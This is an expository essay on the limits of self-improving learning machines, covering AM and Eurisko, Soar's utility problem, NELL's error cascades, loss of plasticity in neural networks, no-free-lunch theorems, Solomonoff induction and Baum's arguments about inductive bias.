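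This explanation also weakens the case that all learning machines must stall. On this account, a program could keep making discoveries if it kept inventing a vocabulary in which its latest concepts had short definitions. Eurisko did a little of this, adding about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics. Lenat thought the set of slots would have to keep growing for the program to avoid getting stuck again.

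### A step that worked only once

Ken Haase of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly reimplemented AM and Eurisko in the 1980s and then built his own discovery program, Cyrano. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) agrees that a program's representation has to fit its domain, and adds that the program must be able to use the concepts it produces to make further discoveries.

Part of the reason is the number of possible combinations. A program that can only combine its 115 starting concepts in pairs has 13,225 ordered pairs to try for each way of combining them, and then it has nothing left to do. If it can also combine the results with each other, the second round has about 175 million pairs. The program then no longer runs out of pairs early, but it needs good heuristics to choose among them.

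Haase found that AM's most important step, Canonize, failed this requirement. It turned lists into numbers and then never worked again. It could recognize only a few kinds of grouping, all based on simple changes to lists, such as adding or rearranging items. The numbers it produced were strings of Ts, with no further structure for it to work on. In Haase's view, Lenat made the connection between a string of Ts and all lists of that length when he named the strings "numbers".

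This helps explain why AM never reached fractions. One way to construct fractions is to take pairs of whole numbers and treat (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) as the same thing. That is the same kind of step as treating all three-item lists as the number 3, but Canonize couldn't do it with numbers.

Cyrano's version of Canonize created an actual class, such as the class of all lists with five elements, which the program could then use like any other concept. Haase expected this to lead to fractions and modular (clock) arithmetic. In 1987 Cyrano hadn't got that far, and Haase still had no good way to discard unpromising classes. He had identified a defect in AM, but he hadn't shown that repairing it would keep a program making discoveries.

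Haase's explanation is compatible with the one about Lisp. A program could meet his requirement and still stall because its definitions had grown too long, or it could have short definitions that its most important heuristic could not use.

### Doubts about what AM did

All these explanations assume that Lenat's account of AM is more or less accurate. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that the program's techniques were "somewhat obscure", however impressive its performance. They used AM as an example of the wider problem of AI researchers building large programs without stating clearly what made them work. They also compared Lenat's descriptions of AM with one another, which raised doubts about how well the published account matched the program.

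Lenat conceded some sloppiness. He had listed separately some rules that the program combined into large blocks of code, so by one count AM had about 150 rules instead of 242. He maintained that its control loop was as simple as he had said and that the complexity was in the rules. This defence is only partial, because a large block of code may produce many of the results that a reader would credit to a short, general heuristic.

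Accounts differ even on how AM discovered primes. Lenat's trace shows AM searching for numbers with extremely few divisors. Haase writes that AM found that some factorizations were pairs, and that this led it to primes through a rule for overlapping concepts. The two accounts may describe different runs, but the difference matters for determining which heuristic led to the discovery.

Ritchie and Hanna's criticism makes AM weaker evidence for either side, since a program whose workings are unclear can't show that simple heuristics lead to discovery, or that they must eventually fail. It does not explain why AM stalled. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had followed it up with studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase, by contrast, praised Lenat for returning to AM's failures, which he thought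 unusual in AI. Both judgments have some merit, since Lenat did follow AM up, but mostly by building another large program, which made it hard to tell which change had made the difference.

Source code for both programs survives in old files from the Stanford AI laboratory that are now public. No one seems to have published a rerun of it that tests the explanations for the stall, so Haase's partial reconstruction is still the closest thing to an independent check.

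### Knowledge first

Lenat came to think that a program must already know a great deal before it can learn much by itself. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) argues that a learner without a teacher needs a strong model of its domain. His example is a program with three rules for chemical spills, which recommend lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out and the program changes all three rules to recommend lye, the new rules work for acetic and hydrochloric acid, because lye also neutralizes acid. But the rule for sulphuric acid fails, because lime also forms an insoluble compound with that acid, which settles out, and lye doesn't. A program can't tell which rules it may safely change unless it knows why they worked.

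In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a computer the everyday knowledge that people seldom state, such as that water flows downhill and that dead people stay dead. He planned for staff to enter this knowledge by hand until the program knew enough to learn from ordinary text, and for the program eventually to make its own discoveries. The project began at a research consortium in Texas and moved in the 1990s to a company, Cycorp, which Lenat led until his death in 2023. By then Cyc contained tens of millions of statements and had some commercial and government users, but it had not become the independent discoverer Lenat had planned.

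Cyc's history doesn't refute Lenat's lesson, because he could always say that the program still knew too little. Eurisko's tournament wins are harder to reconcile with it. Lenat thought Eurisko benefited from lacking common sense, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like. It knew the rules of the game and could test a new fleet in half an hour or less, and it needed little other knowledge to design one.

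## Why other learning systems stop improving

AM and Eurisko stalled while looking for new concepts. Many learning programs of the 1980s had the more modest aim of solving a known kind of problem with less work each time. The most ambitious was Soar, which John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell designed as a basis for general intelligence. Hall counts it among the general architectures that were meant to learn as people do but didn't. In his view, some of these systems learned from experience but only within a predefined area, and the others were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

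### Speed without new knowledge

Soar works towards a goal by choosing one step after another. When its rules don't determine the next step, it reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. Once it succeeds, a process called chunking stores a new rule, or chunk. The rule's conditions are the facts the result depended on, and its action is the result. The next time those facts hold, the rule supplies the result directly, so Soar avoids the impasse. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) called chunking a general learning mechanism.

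Dietterich argues in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* that chunking by itself only makes a program faster. His test is what a program would do with unlimited computing time before each action. Two programs that would behave identically under this condition have the same knowledge, even if one is faster. A program gains knowledge only if its behaviour under this condition would change.

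One of his examples is a program that decides whether one object can safely rest on another. It starts with general rules that let it prove the answer for any pair, but slowly. Its teacher shows it an object with volume 3 and density 2 on top of one with volume 5 and density 4. The program proves that this is safe, identifies the facts the proof used, and extracts the shortcut that *x* can go on *y* if volume times density is smaller for *x*. This method is called explanation-based learning. The shortcut saves a great deal of work, but the program could already have answered the same questions without it.

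A program that stores facts and draws conclusions from them can work out that Socrates is mortal if it is given the facts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. However long it runs, it cannot work out whether Homer is mortal until someone adds that Homer is a man. Another program, ID3, goes beyond the facts it is given. From a small red square labelled pretty and a large black square labelled ugly, it concludes that all red things are pretty and all black things are ugly. Size would have separated the two examples just as well, so the choice of colour was arbitrary.

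Dietterich shows that a program without any input can never gain knowledge in his sense. (He counts a source of randomness as an input.) If the program computes until it has drawn every conclusion it can, and does so again a year later, it will behave the same way both times, although it may get there sooner the second time because it has saved some of its results. Chunking is a way of saving results, so the argument applies to it. When Soar receives facts from outside, chunking can help store them, as Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell showed in 1987, but it doesn't make the kind of leap that ID3 makes.

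Soar stops improving on a problem once the rules it has learned, called chunks, fully cover it. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, timed Soar on a set of small tasks. One task, on syllogisms, took 8.5 seconds before chunking and 0.8 seconds afterwards, with 11 new rules. Soar makes chunks only after an impasse, and a problem that its chunks fully cover doesn't cause one, so more practice on the same syllogisms would teach it nothing.

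Dietterich's distinction is sound, but like the bound on algorithmic information, it leaves out computing time, which can determine whether a program solves a problem at all. A search with ten options at each of twelve steps has 10¹² paths, which take over eleven days to check at a million a second. If learned rules cut the options to three at each step, about 531,000 paths remain and the search takes about half a second.

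Whether a program gains knowledge or only speed also depends on what one counts as the system. LEX, a program that solves integrals, learned rules about which method to try first. The whole program gained only speed, since it could already solve the same integrals by trying everything. But the part that chooses methods gained knowledge, because it couldn't make any choices before. Ashby's argument about self-organization similarly depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

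### Rules that cost more than they save

Even as a way to gain speed, learning can fail, because a program has to check whether a rule applies before it can use it. Suppose a rule costs 1 millisecond to check on every problem and saves 500 milliseconds on one problem in 1,000. Its average saving is 0.5 milliseconds, so it loses 0.5 milliseconds per problem. In general, a rule gains

*ps* − *c*

per problem, where *p* is the share of problems on which it helps, *s* is the time it then saves and *c* is the cost of checking it. The rule above would have to help on more than one problem in 500 to be worth having. A program that has learned a hundred such rules is 50 milliseconds slower on every problem than it was when it knew none of them.

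Steven Minton called this the utility problem. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) describes precautions against it in PRODIGY, a planning program that learns rules from explanations of its own successes and failures. PRODIGY simplifies its new rules, then tracks how much time each one takes and saves. Zito-Wolf (1991), reviewing Minton's 1988 book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, reports that the program typically keeps only about 20 per cent of them. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times as fast in three test domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. This was close to what hand-written rules achieved.

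Zito-Wolf had expected larger gains, because a rule that removes options at every step should help more on longer problems. Cutting four options to two at each step makes a five-step search 32 times smaller and a ten-step search 1,024 times smaller. The published results didn't clearly show this pattern, although some individual problems did.

A rule is also hard to value by itself. *COMPOSER*, which describes a later method, defines a rule's value by the change it makes to the particular planner that receives it. If two rules steered a planner away from the same dead end, either alone might save 500 milliseconds. Once the planner had one of them, the other would only add the time needed to check it, so someone who measured each rule separately would mistakenly keep both.

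Tambe and colleagues found the same problem in Soar. On a magic-square puzzle, five chunks cut the number of steps by a factor of more than six, but each step took about 25 times as long, so the total time spent checking rules rose fourfold. Only four of the several dozen tasks in Soar's history showed this problem, but Soar had no way to predict when a new chunk would cause it.

In their grid example, Soar has to find a route of four moves between two points, with four possible directions at each point. The chunk it learns applies whenever some route of four moves leads to the goal, and recommends the first move of that route. To check this condition, Soar has to follow every route of that length, which takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches. The original search needed only four at each step. In effect, the chunk moves the search from solving the problem to checking the rule, where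 Soar can't use its knowledge to guide the search.

The remedy was to restrict what a rule could express. If each connection has to be labelled up, down, left or right, Soar learns a rule for one particular route, such as up, right, up, right, which takes four partial matches to check. Each rule is less general, so Soar needs 25 of them, and 100 partial matches in total, to cover every destination that the old general rule covered. With routes of ten moves, the general rule takes about 1.4 million partial matches, while the 121 specific rules take 1,210 in total.

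| Task | Form of the rules | Before learning | After learning | Chunks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | general | 23.4 s | 12.7 s | 17 |
| Grid | restricted | 19.8 s | 3.1 s | 142 |
| Magic square | general | 13.9 s | 18.7 s | 5 |
| Magic square | restricted | 12.6 s | 2.7 s | 5 |

The run times that Tambe and colleagues report for the two tasks support the analysis. But the restriction doesn't help if Soar has to learn a route to every leaf of a branching tree, because it then needs one specific rule for each leaf, and checking them all takes as long as checking the general rule. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes another approach, a variant of Soar in which using a learned rule never takes more computation than the problem solving it came from.

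Even rules that are quick to check individually can slow a program down if there are enough of them. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* examined a system with 113,938 learned rules and found that the standard ways of checking them scaled poorly to that many. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, then tested a varied set of systems that had each learned at least 100,000 rules. With the best existing method, checking time grew in proportion to the number of rules. His improved method skips work on part of a rule when another part has nothing to match. It greatly reduced the slowdown in every system he tested and eliminated it in some.

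A simpler cure is to stop learning before performance declines. Holder (1992) measured a planner's speed as it learned more and more ready-made sequences of actions. Speed rose to a peak and then declined, and the planner finished at 67 per cent of its best speed in one domain and 76 per cent in another. Further learning would have lowered these figures. He found similar curves for programs that learn to classify examples, though these decline for a different reason, because they begin to fit accidents of the training data. Holder proposed predicting the peak and halting there, which protects performance but prevents any further improvement. Doorenbos objects similarly to methods that only limit the number of rules, because they prevent a program from ever acquiring the vast knowledge it may need.

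*Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* predicts that in some cases a program called STATIC, which analyses a domain's description without solving any training problems, can match what PRODIGY learns from practice. This prediction connects the utility problem with Dietterich's distinction, since it is what one would expect if PRODIGY's practice only uncovers shortcuts that the description already implies.

### Errors that feed on themselves

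A program that takes in new facts is not subject to Dietterich's limit, but some of those facts may be false. The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, began reading the web at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2010. Tom Mitchell's group gave it a list of categories, such as cities and sports teams, and ten to fifteen examples of each. NELL looked for phrases that often surround the examples, used those phrases to find new members of the category, and added the best-supported ones to its store. It then used the enlarged store to find more phrases. Checks such as a rule that nothing can be both a city and a person limited the damage from mistakes.

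In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) report that NELL collected 242,453 beliefs in its first 67 days. They estimated that 74 per cent of these were correct. Precision, the share of new beliefs that were correct, fell from about 90 per cent in the first third of the run to 71 per cent in the second and 57 per cent in the last. Earlier mistakes may not explain all of this decline, because a program that starts with its best-supported candidates is left with harder ones.

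The spread of an error is easy to follow in the baked goods category, however. Steve Lohr described it in the *New York Times* in October 2010. NELL did well at first, listing pies, breads and cakes. Then it classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good. It had read the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies", so when it read "I deleted my files", it inferred that files were probably baked goods too. Mitchell called the result an avalanche of mistakes.

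Turing's threshold for ideas also applies to errors, which die out if each one leads on average to fewer than one more. A learner can therefore tolerate a low, steady rate of mistakes as long as its checks catch them faster than they multiply.

People had to do some of that checking for NELL. It ran unassisted for about six months, and Lohr reports that accuracy lagged well behind in roughly a quarter of its categories and relations. From June 2010, the researchers spent about five minutes every two weeks looking over each category and relation and correcting blatant errors. In *Never-Ending Learning* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues reported that NELL had stored 120 million beliefs, held with varying degrees of confidence, and that its reading had continued to improve. So the early decline in precision didn't permanently stop NELL from improving, but its later improvement came with human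 correction.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Neural networks can fail in a different way, even when every example they receive is correct. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, *Nature*, 2024). In one experiment, each task was to tell two classes of object apart in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The network trained on one pair of classes, was tested on new pictures from the same pair, and then moved on to another pair without starting afresh.

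The pairs came in random order, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones. A 2023 preprint of the work reports accuracy of 89 per cent on an early task and 77 per cent on the 2,000th. The error rate had more than doubled, and the network was doing about as well as one with no hidden layers, which can only add up weighted pixel values. Each test covered only the latest pair, so accuracy fell because the network had become worse at learning, not because it had forgotten earlier pairs.

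A new network starts with small random weights, which give its units many different responses for training to build on. During long training, the network loses this variety as some units stop responding to any input and others become duplicates. The weights also grow so large that further training changes the network's behaviour slowly.

The remedy, continual backpropagation, continually restores some variety. It tracks how much each unit contributes to the rest of the network and occasionally replaces one of the least useful with a new random unit. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't disturb what the network already does, and it is protected from replacement for a period so that it has time to become useful. At one rate used in the experiments, the algorithm replaces one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 training steps. With this change, networks kept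 learning new tasks well through the whole sequence. The paper concludes that methods of this kind maintain plasticity "indefinitely", but a finite sequence of tasks can't establish that.

For language models, researchers have worked mostly on a related problem, forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on an older set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent when training could change all the weights, and by 71 per cent with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. When the researchers updated only the memory entries most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11 per cent, and the model learned the facts equally well.

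How much a model forgets also depends on how it learns. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that models forget less when they learn a new task by trial and reward than when they learn to copy given answers. Forgetting increased with how far training changed a model's behaviour on the new task, and learning from its own attempts keeps that change small. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and three colleagues obtained a similar benefit without a reward. The model sees a worked example, answers with its help, and then trains to give such answers without it. A single model learned several skills one after another this way and kept the earlier ones.

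*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a result closer to the loss of plasticity. The study compared the same small model at two points in its initial training, after 2.3 trillion words and word fragments and after 3 trillion. After identical further training to follow instructions, the version with more initial training scored over 2 per cent lower on several standard tests. This effect is much smaller than the one Dohare's group found. None of these four studies trained a language model on thousands of different tasks in sequence, so it remains unclear whether one would eventually stop learning.

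### Minsky on baby machines

In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Minsky turned against the plan of starting with a simple machine and letting it learn the rest. He wrote that several projects to build such "baby machines" had made progress at first but then stopped extending themselves. He suspected that they had failed to develop good new ways to represent knowledge. That explanation fits AM well but not NELL, which classified internet cookies as food even though it had good categories for both food and computers.

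Minsky also gave three more general reasons why improvement becomes harder:

- The better a system already works, the more likely it is that any given change will make it worse.
- The better one method works, the less reason there is to develop another, especially one that takes practice before it pays. Someone who types 40 words a minute with two fingers will drop to perhaps 15 on first trying to use all ten.
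- The more the parts of a system interact, the more likely a change is to have side effects that nobody expected.

He proposed giving a machine many ways of representing and thinking about a problem from the start, so that when it gets stuck with one, it can switch to another.

Minsky's three reasons apply to almost any complex learner, but they make improvement harder, not impossible. A typist who expects to type for another thirty years can accept a month of worse typing. A machine can do the same only if its design allows a temporary loss in performance.

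The plateaus in Soar, NELL and Dohare's networks differ in how far a better design could remove them. Loss of plasticity in Dohare's networks looks most like a design flaw, since replacing a few units prevented it for as long as the experiments ran. The utility problem in Soar is partly a design flaw, since Doorenbos removed much of the slowdown without discarding any knowledge. The time needed for some kinds of lookup also grows very slowly. For example, finding a name in a sorted list takes at most 17 comparisons with 100,000 names and 27 with a hundred million. Rules with many variable conditions are harder to index, and Tambe and colleagues know of no method of checking them that avoids explosive growth in computation in the worst case.

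Dietterich's limit applies to every learner without input, but a learner can escape it with just a camera or a web connection. It still faces the danger NELL ran into if it can make mistakes and builds on its own conclusions. Better checks reduce that danger, as five minutes of human attention every two weeks did for NELL, but a learner that works without people needs another source of checks.

Finite storage also limits every learner. Once its memory is full, a learner can improve only by replacing what it has with something more useful. Continual backpropagation replaces units this way, and PRODIGY replaces rules. Eventually the replacements stop helping, unless the machine can add memory.

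## The argument that every learner needs a bias

A camera or a web connection gives a learner new facts, but it still has to decide how to generalize from them. Dietterich's example program ID3 had to choose between colour and size when both separated its two examples equally well. One of the arguments that Hall collects turns this need to choose into a limit on every learner:

1. Every learner has an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data.
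2. Faster learning requires a stronger bias.
3. A stronger bias narrows what a learner can learn.
4. A learner must be reasonably fast to be of any use.
5. So every usable learner has a limited range, and none can improve without limit.

Hall adds that a strong bias makes a learner more likely to get stuck at a local optimum. He compares the argument to an old trade-off in AI, where specialized methods are brittle and general ones work only on trivially small problems.

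### Eight kinds of oatmeal

Tom Mitchell, who later led the NELL project, argued for the first premise in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). He defined a bias as any basis for choosing one generalization over another, other than consistency with the examples. He argued that a learner without a bias cannot go beyond the examples it has seen.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A rule marks each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. After someone has tried five kinds, 2³ = 8 rules still fit. For each untried kind, four of these rules predict "tasty" and four predict "not tasty", so the examples give no reason to guess either way.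 The rules still split evenly after a sixth or seventh kind, so a learner without a bias can find out whether a kind is tasty only by trying it.

Now suppose a learner considers only eight rules: always tasty, never tasty, and two for each feature (tasty exactly when the bowl has it, or exactly when it lacks it). Three bowls are enough if one is only hot, one is only bright and one only reeks. Each rule gives a different set of answers for these bowls, so the learner can identify the right one and predict the other five kinds. But if bowls are tasty exactly when they are hot and don't reek, the learner will settle on "tasty when hot". Once it tries a bowl that is hot and reeks, none of its rules will fit, because the right one isn't among the eight.

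This learner is fast, biased and limited, as the argument predicts, but it is limited because it excludes the other 248 rules. Another learner could start with the same eight rules and consider the rest only when all eight have failed. It would be just as fast when one of the eight is correct, and it could still learn any of the 256. The third premise is therefore true of a bias that excludes hypotheses, but not of one that only ranks them.

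### When all worlds are equally likely

The "no free lunch" theorem seems to show that ranking doesn't help either. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, the computer scientist David Wolpert (1996) compared how well learners do on cases outside their training data. He proved that if all possible rules count equally, every learner has the same average error on those cases.

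In the oatmeal example, any learner that has seen five bowls must guess about the three untried kinds. Whatever it guesses, one of the eight rules that still fit makes all three guesses right, three make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right, so the average error is one half.

The theorem applies even to perverse learners. Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means holding back some of the data and picking the method that best predicts those data. Anti-cross-validation, which picks the method that predicts them worst, does just as well when averaged over all rules.

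Counting all rules equally amounts to assuming that a fair coin decided how each kind of bowl tastes. The bowls already tried would then carry no information about the others, so nobody could learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorem has little significance as a comparison of learners because it assumes that learning is impossible.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says he uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, not as a belief about the world. He also gives a version of the theorem that compares methods across all possible ways of assigning probabilities to worlds. If one method does better under some assignments, it does correspondingly worse under the others. So pointing out that real worlds are not equally likely doesn't show which method suits them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over assignments needs a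 justification as much as averaging over worlds did.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a weaker statement that needs no averaging. For any learner that relies on data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. This supports the first premise but doesn't imply a ceiling on improvement. They also cite Gordon Belot's results on predicting sequences of 0s and 1s, where every computable predictor has a rival that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too. If there is always a better predictor, there is no best one at which improvement would have to stop.

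### Solomonoff's ranking

Ray Solomonoff, who had described an inductive inference machine at Dartmouth, later found a way to rank every pattern that a computer can produce. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, gives each program for a chosen universal computer a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at 1 or less.

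Let *M*(*x*) be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the sequence *x*. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is then

*M*(*x*1) / *M*(*x*).

Suppose a program of 1,000 bits produces the whole sequence. *M* never falls below 2^−1000, because that program always contributes that much to it. Each time the method gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, *M* falls by at least half. Since *M* starts at 1 or less, this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence continues.

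Solomonoff published a bound in 1978 that also covers sequences involving chance. Let μ*ₜ* be the true probability that bit *t* is 1, given the earlier bits, and let *Mₜ* be the method's estimate. Then, up to a constant,

Σ E[(*Mₜ* − μ*ₜ*)²] ≤ ½ ln 2 × *K*(μ),

where the sum runs over all the bits, E is the average over the possible sequences, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. If that program has 1,000 bits, the total expected error is at most about 347, even over infinitely many predictions. The errors must therefore shrink towards zero.

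The bound doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorem. If a fair coin decides every bit, the true probability is always one half, so the method learns to predict one half, which is no better than guessing.

Solomonoff's method has a very strong bias towards short programs, yet it excludes no computable pattern. There is still a trade-off between speed and range, because the weights it gives to programs add up to no more than 1. At most 1,024 programs can have a weight of 1/1,024 or more, so a learner that recognizes some patterns quickly must be slower with others. The need for a bias therefore implies only that no learner can be fast at everything, which is much less than the argument claims.

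### Approximations, time and language

No machine can compute *M* exactly, because no general procedure can distinguish programs that will run forever without printing anything more from programs that are merely slow. A machine can approximate *M*(*x*) by running every program up to a certain length for a certain number of steps and adding up the weights of those whose output begins with *x*. As both limits increase, the total rises towards *M*(*x*), although the machine cannot determine how close it is. Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations and concludes that no theorem could limit learners to a fixed level.

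The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that for any predictor a machine can run, there is a computable sequence, meaning one that a program can generate, on which the predictor gets every bit wrong. The program runs the predictor, writes down the opposite of its first prediction, gives it that bit as input, and repeats the process for each later bit. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes from a generalization of this argument that Solomonoff's attempt at universal prediction fails. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that two common defences of the method conflict. When critics object that the weights depend on the choice of computer, defenders appeal to long-run convergence. When critics object that the method is not computable, defenders appeal to approximations. But no computable approximation converges on every computable sequence.

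Putnam's argument rules out a runnable predictor that learns everything, but it doesn't set a ceiling on improvement. A machine can store a sequence that its predictor fails to learn, predict from that sequence for as long as the data match it, and otherwise use its old method. The new predictor can learn everything the old one could, plus the stored sequence. It will fail on another sequence, so the machine can repeat the step forever. These improvements are nearly worthless, though, since each adds only one contrived sequence.

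Time is a more serious problem. At a billion programs a second, trying every 100-bit program would take some 40 trillion years, as long as checking every combination of 100 possible causes. Each extra bit doubles the work. If computers became twice as fast every year, a machine searching this way could consider programs only one bit longer each year. It would have no fixed limit, but it would be useless in practice.

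The method also depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. If a 1,000-bit program can translate from one language to the other, switching languages adds at most 1,000 to the bound on wrong guesses. The increase hardly matters over an endless sequence, but it can make the bound useless to a learner with only 500 observations.

In *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction* (1986), Russell discusses an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green when observed before tomorrow and blue when observed later. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. "Green" has the shorter definition in English, but it would need the longer one in a language with basic words for grue and its opposite. Russell imagines a species of weevil that lives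 only on fixed-date treasury bonds and finds such words natural. A preference for brevity therefore favours the right rule only if the language suits the world, so the choice of language is also a bias.

### Simple regularities in the actual world

Learners may do better in the actual world than in Wolpert's average. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that real data are disproportionately simple, whereas almost all randomly generated data sets are complex.

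Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are also biased towards simplicity. They show that network designs made for one field, such as computer vision, can compress data from seemingly unrelated fields. According to slides on the paper, GPT-3, a language model, is exponentially more likely to generate simple sequences than complex ones. Even GPT models with random weights, before any training, have a bias towards simplicity, so at least some of it comes from their design. The recommendation in the slides is to combine a flexible set of hypotheses with a strong bias towards simple ones, which ranks the hypotheses without excluding many.

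These results count against the claim that a strong bias must confine a learner to a narrow field. They don't prove that the next field will be simple, since that conclusion would be another inference from past to future. People also chose which data to collect, perhaps because they expected to find patterns in them.

Simple patterns can also be hard to find. The physicist Hsu (2009) points out in *Eric Baum* that a compact theory of everything probably wouldn't be very useful for designing jet airplanes, because a useful program also has to run in a reasonable time. Encryption is an extreme case. A good cipher with a 128-bit key can turn a file of zeros into what looks like noise, even though a short program produced it. Trying every key at a billion keys per second would take about 10²² years.

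### Learning a bias

A learner can also acquire a better bias. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (1982), Utgoff and Mitchell noted that a learner with a fixed language may be unable to describe the right concept. They proposed a framework for extending the language automatically, using several sources of knowledge to suggest plausible additions. In the oatmeal example, a useful addition would be "hot and not reeking". In 1995, Gordon and desJardins treated the choice of a bias as a search one level above the search for a rule.

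Russell gives the example of a traveller who meets her first Italian. He speaks Italian, and she concludes that all Italians do. His name is Giuseppe, but she doesn't conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe. Her one example supports both generalizations equally well. She treats them differently because she knows that people in the same country usually share a language but have many different names. Experience with other countries has given her a suitable bias for Italy.

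She then needs a reason to expect Italy to resemble other countries. A still more general regularity may provide one, but Russell accepts that the series must end in simple generalization from instances. Wolpert likewise considers using results from past problems to learn which methods suit the real world, and notes that a no-free-lunch theorem applies to this learning too.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer this argument for ordinary machine learning by pointing out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that somebody has chosen for the problem. Theory can show that such an algorithm does well relative to the model, without showing that the model is right. This answer doesn't cover a machine that must choose its own models. Its algorithm and its way of choosing models together form one larger procedure that goes from data to conclusions, and that procedure must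 have a bias.

The regress is a problem for anyone who wants a proof that induction will work, because the highest level has nothing above it to justify it, but the regress doesn't imply a limit on improvement. The rule at the top has to be fixed, like the basic rules of Turing's learning machine, but it limits improvement only if it permanently excludes some biases. Suppose a learner has worked in 100 kitchens, and in each a single feature decided whether the oatmeal was tasty. In the next kitchen, it can try the single-feature rules first and may need only three bowls. If that kitchen is an exception, a learner that kept the other rules in reserve loses a little time, but one that discarded them can't learn the correct rule. Hall replies that a community can search among biases even if its individual members get theirs wrong.

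### Baum's defence

Hall cites Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, as a supporter of the original argument. In *What is Thought?* (2004), Baum explains understanding as the work of a compact program that exploits the structure of the world. Finding such a program takes an enormous search, and he thinks evolution did most of that search. In his view, people learn quickly because their DNA restricts them to meaningful possibilities.

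Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's estimates that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits long and that the search that led to humans involved roughly 10³⁵ creatures. Trying every program of that length would be infeasible. Even an algorithm that could find the best program of *n* bits after only *n*⁴ trials would need about 4 × 10³¹ trials. Evolution could have managed that many, but a machine that made a billion trials a second would need more than a million billion years. Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, puts the number of creatures at 10⁴⁴ and calls direct attempts to simulate evolution hopeless.

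Baum's main example of a specialized ability is language. A 40-year-old can learn to ride a bicycle or go to medical school, but cannot pick up a language as easily as a child. Groups of children can even create a full language from the pidgin their parents speak. This is evidence that children have a special ability to learn languages. But people can also learn modern medicine, which evolution did not prepare them for, and this is a problem for any claim that all human learning is specialized.

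Baum's book convinced the reviewer at Bayesian Investor Blog (*Book Review*, 2004) that truly general-purpose learning machines won't work. Laakso was less persuaded. In his review, also titled *What Is Thought?*, he accepts that learning needs some bias to get started, but complains that Baum doesn't explain what it means for learning to be "biased in". Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, used simulations to study how evolution could give neural networks a structure that helps them learn. Their findings would support part of Baum's account, but *eLife*'s editors judged the evidence incomplete.

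Baum makes a good case that a suitable bias is hard to find, but he does not show that a learner must reach a limit. On his own account, evolution became better at searching. Once there were genes that controlled whole structures, such as one that in effect means "build an eye here", mutations could rearrange useful parts instead of changing meaningless fragments. Baum also argues that people have kept adding to their evolved abilities by passing on useful ideas through speech. His 2008 project relied on a similar process. He planned a tool with which people and computers would build programs together, and he wanted to use it to improve the tool itself until it could learn from solved examples and descriptions in ordinary language.

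Baum's case against general learning machines therefore depends on whether they would have to repeat evolution's search. Hsu suggests that they could "cheat" by using what nature has already produced, for example by emulating the human brain. Training language models on human writing is another shortcut, because that writing contains much of what people have learned. Baum also argues that finding compact programs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. But a learner doesn't need the shortest possible program, only one short enough to generalize well, and Palermo thinks some form of hill-climbing could find one.

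Some tasks don't require an evolved bias. Hsu reports that Baum's first project at his new company was to be a world-class Go program. AlphaZero later reached that level through self-play, although its designers had chosen its network and search method, and the rules of Go determined who had won.

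## How a system can tell that a change to itself is an improvement

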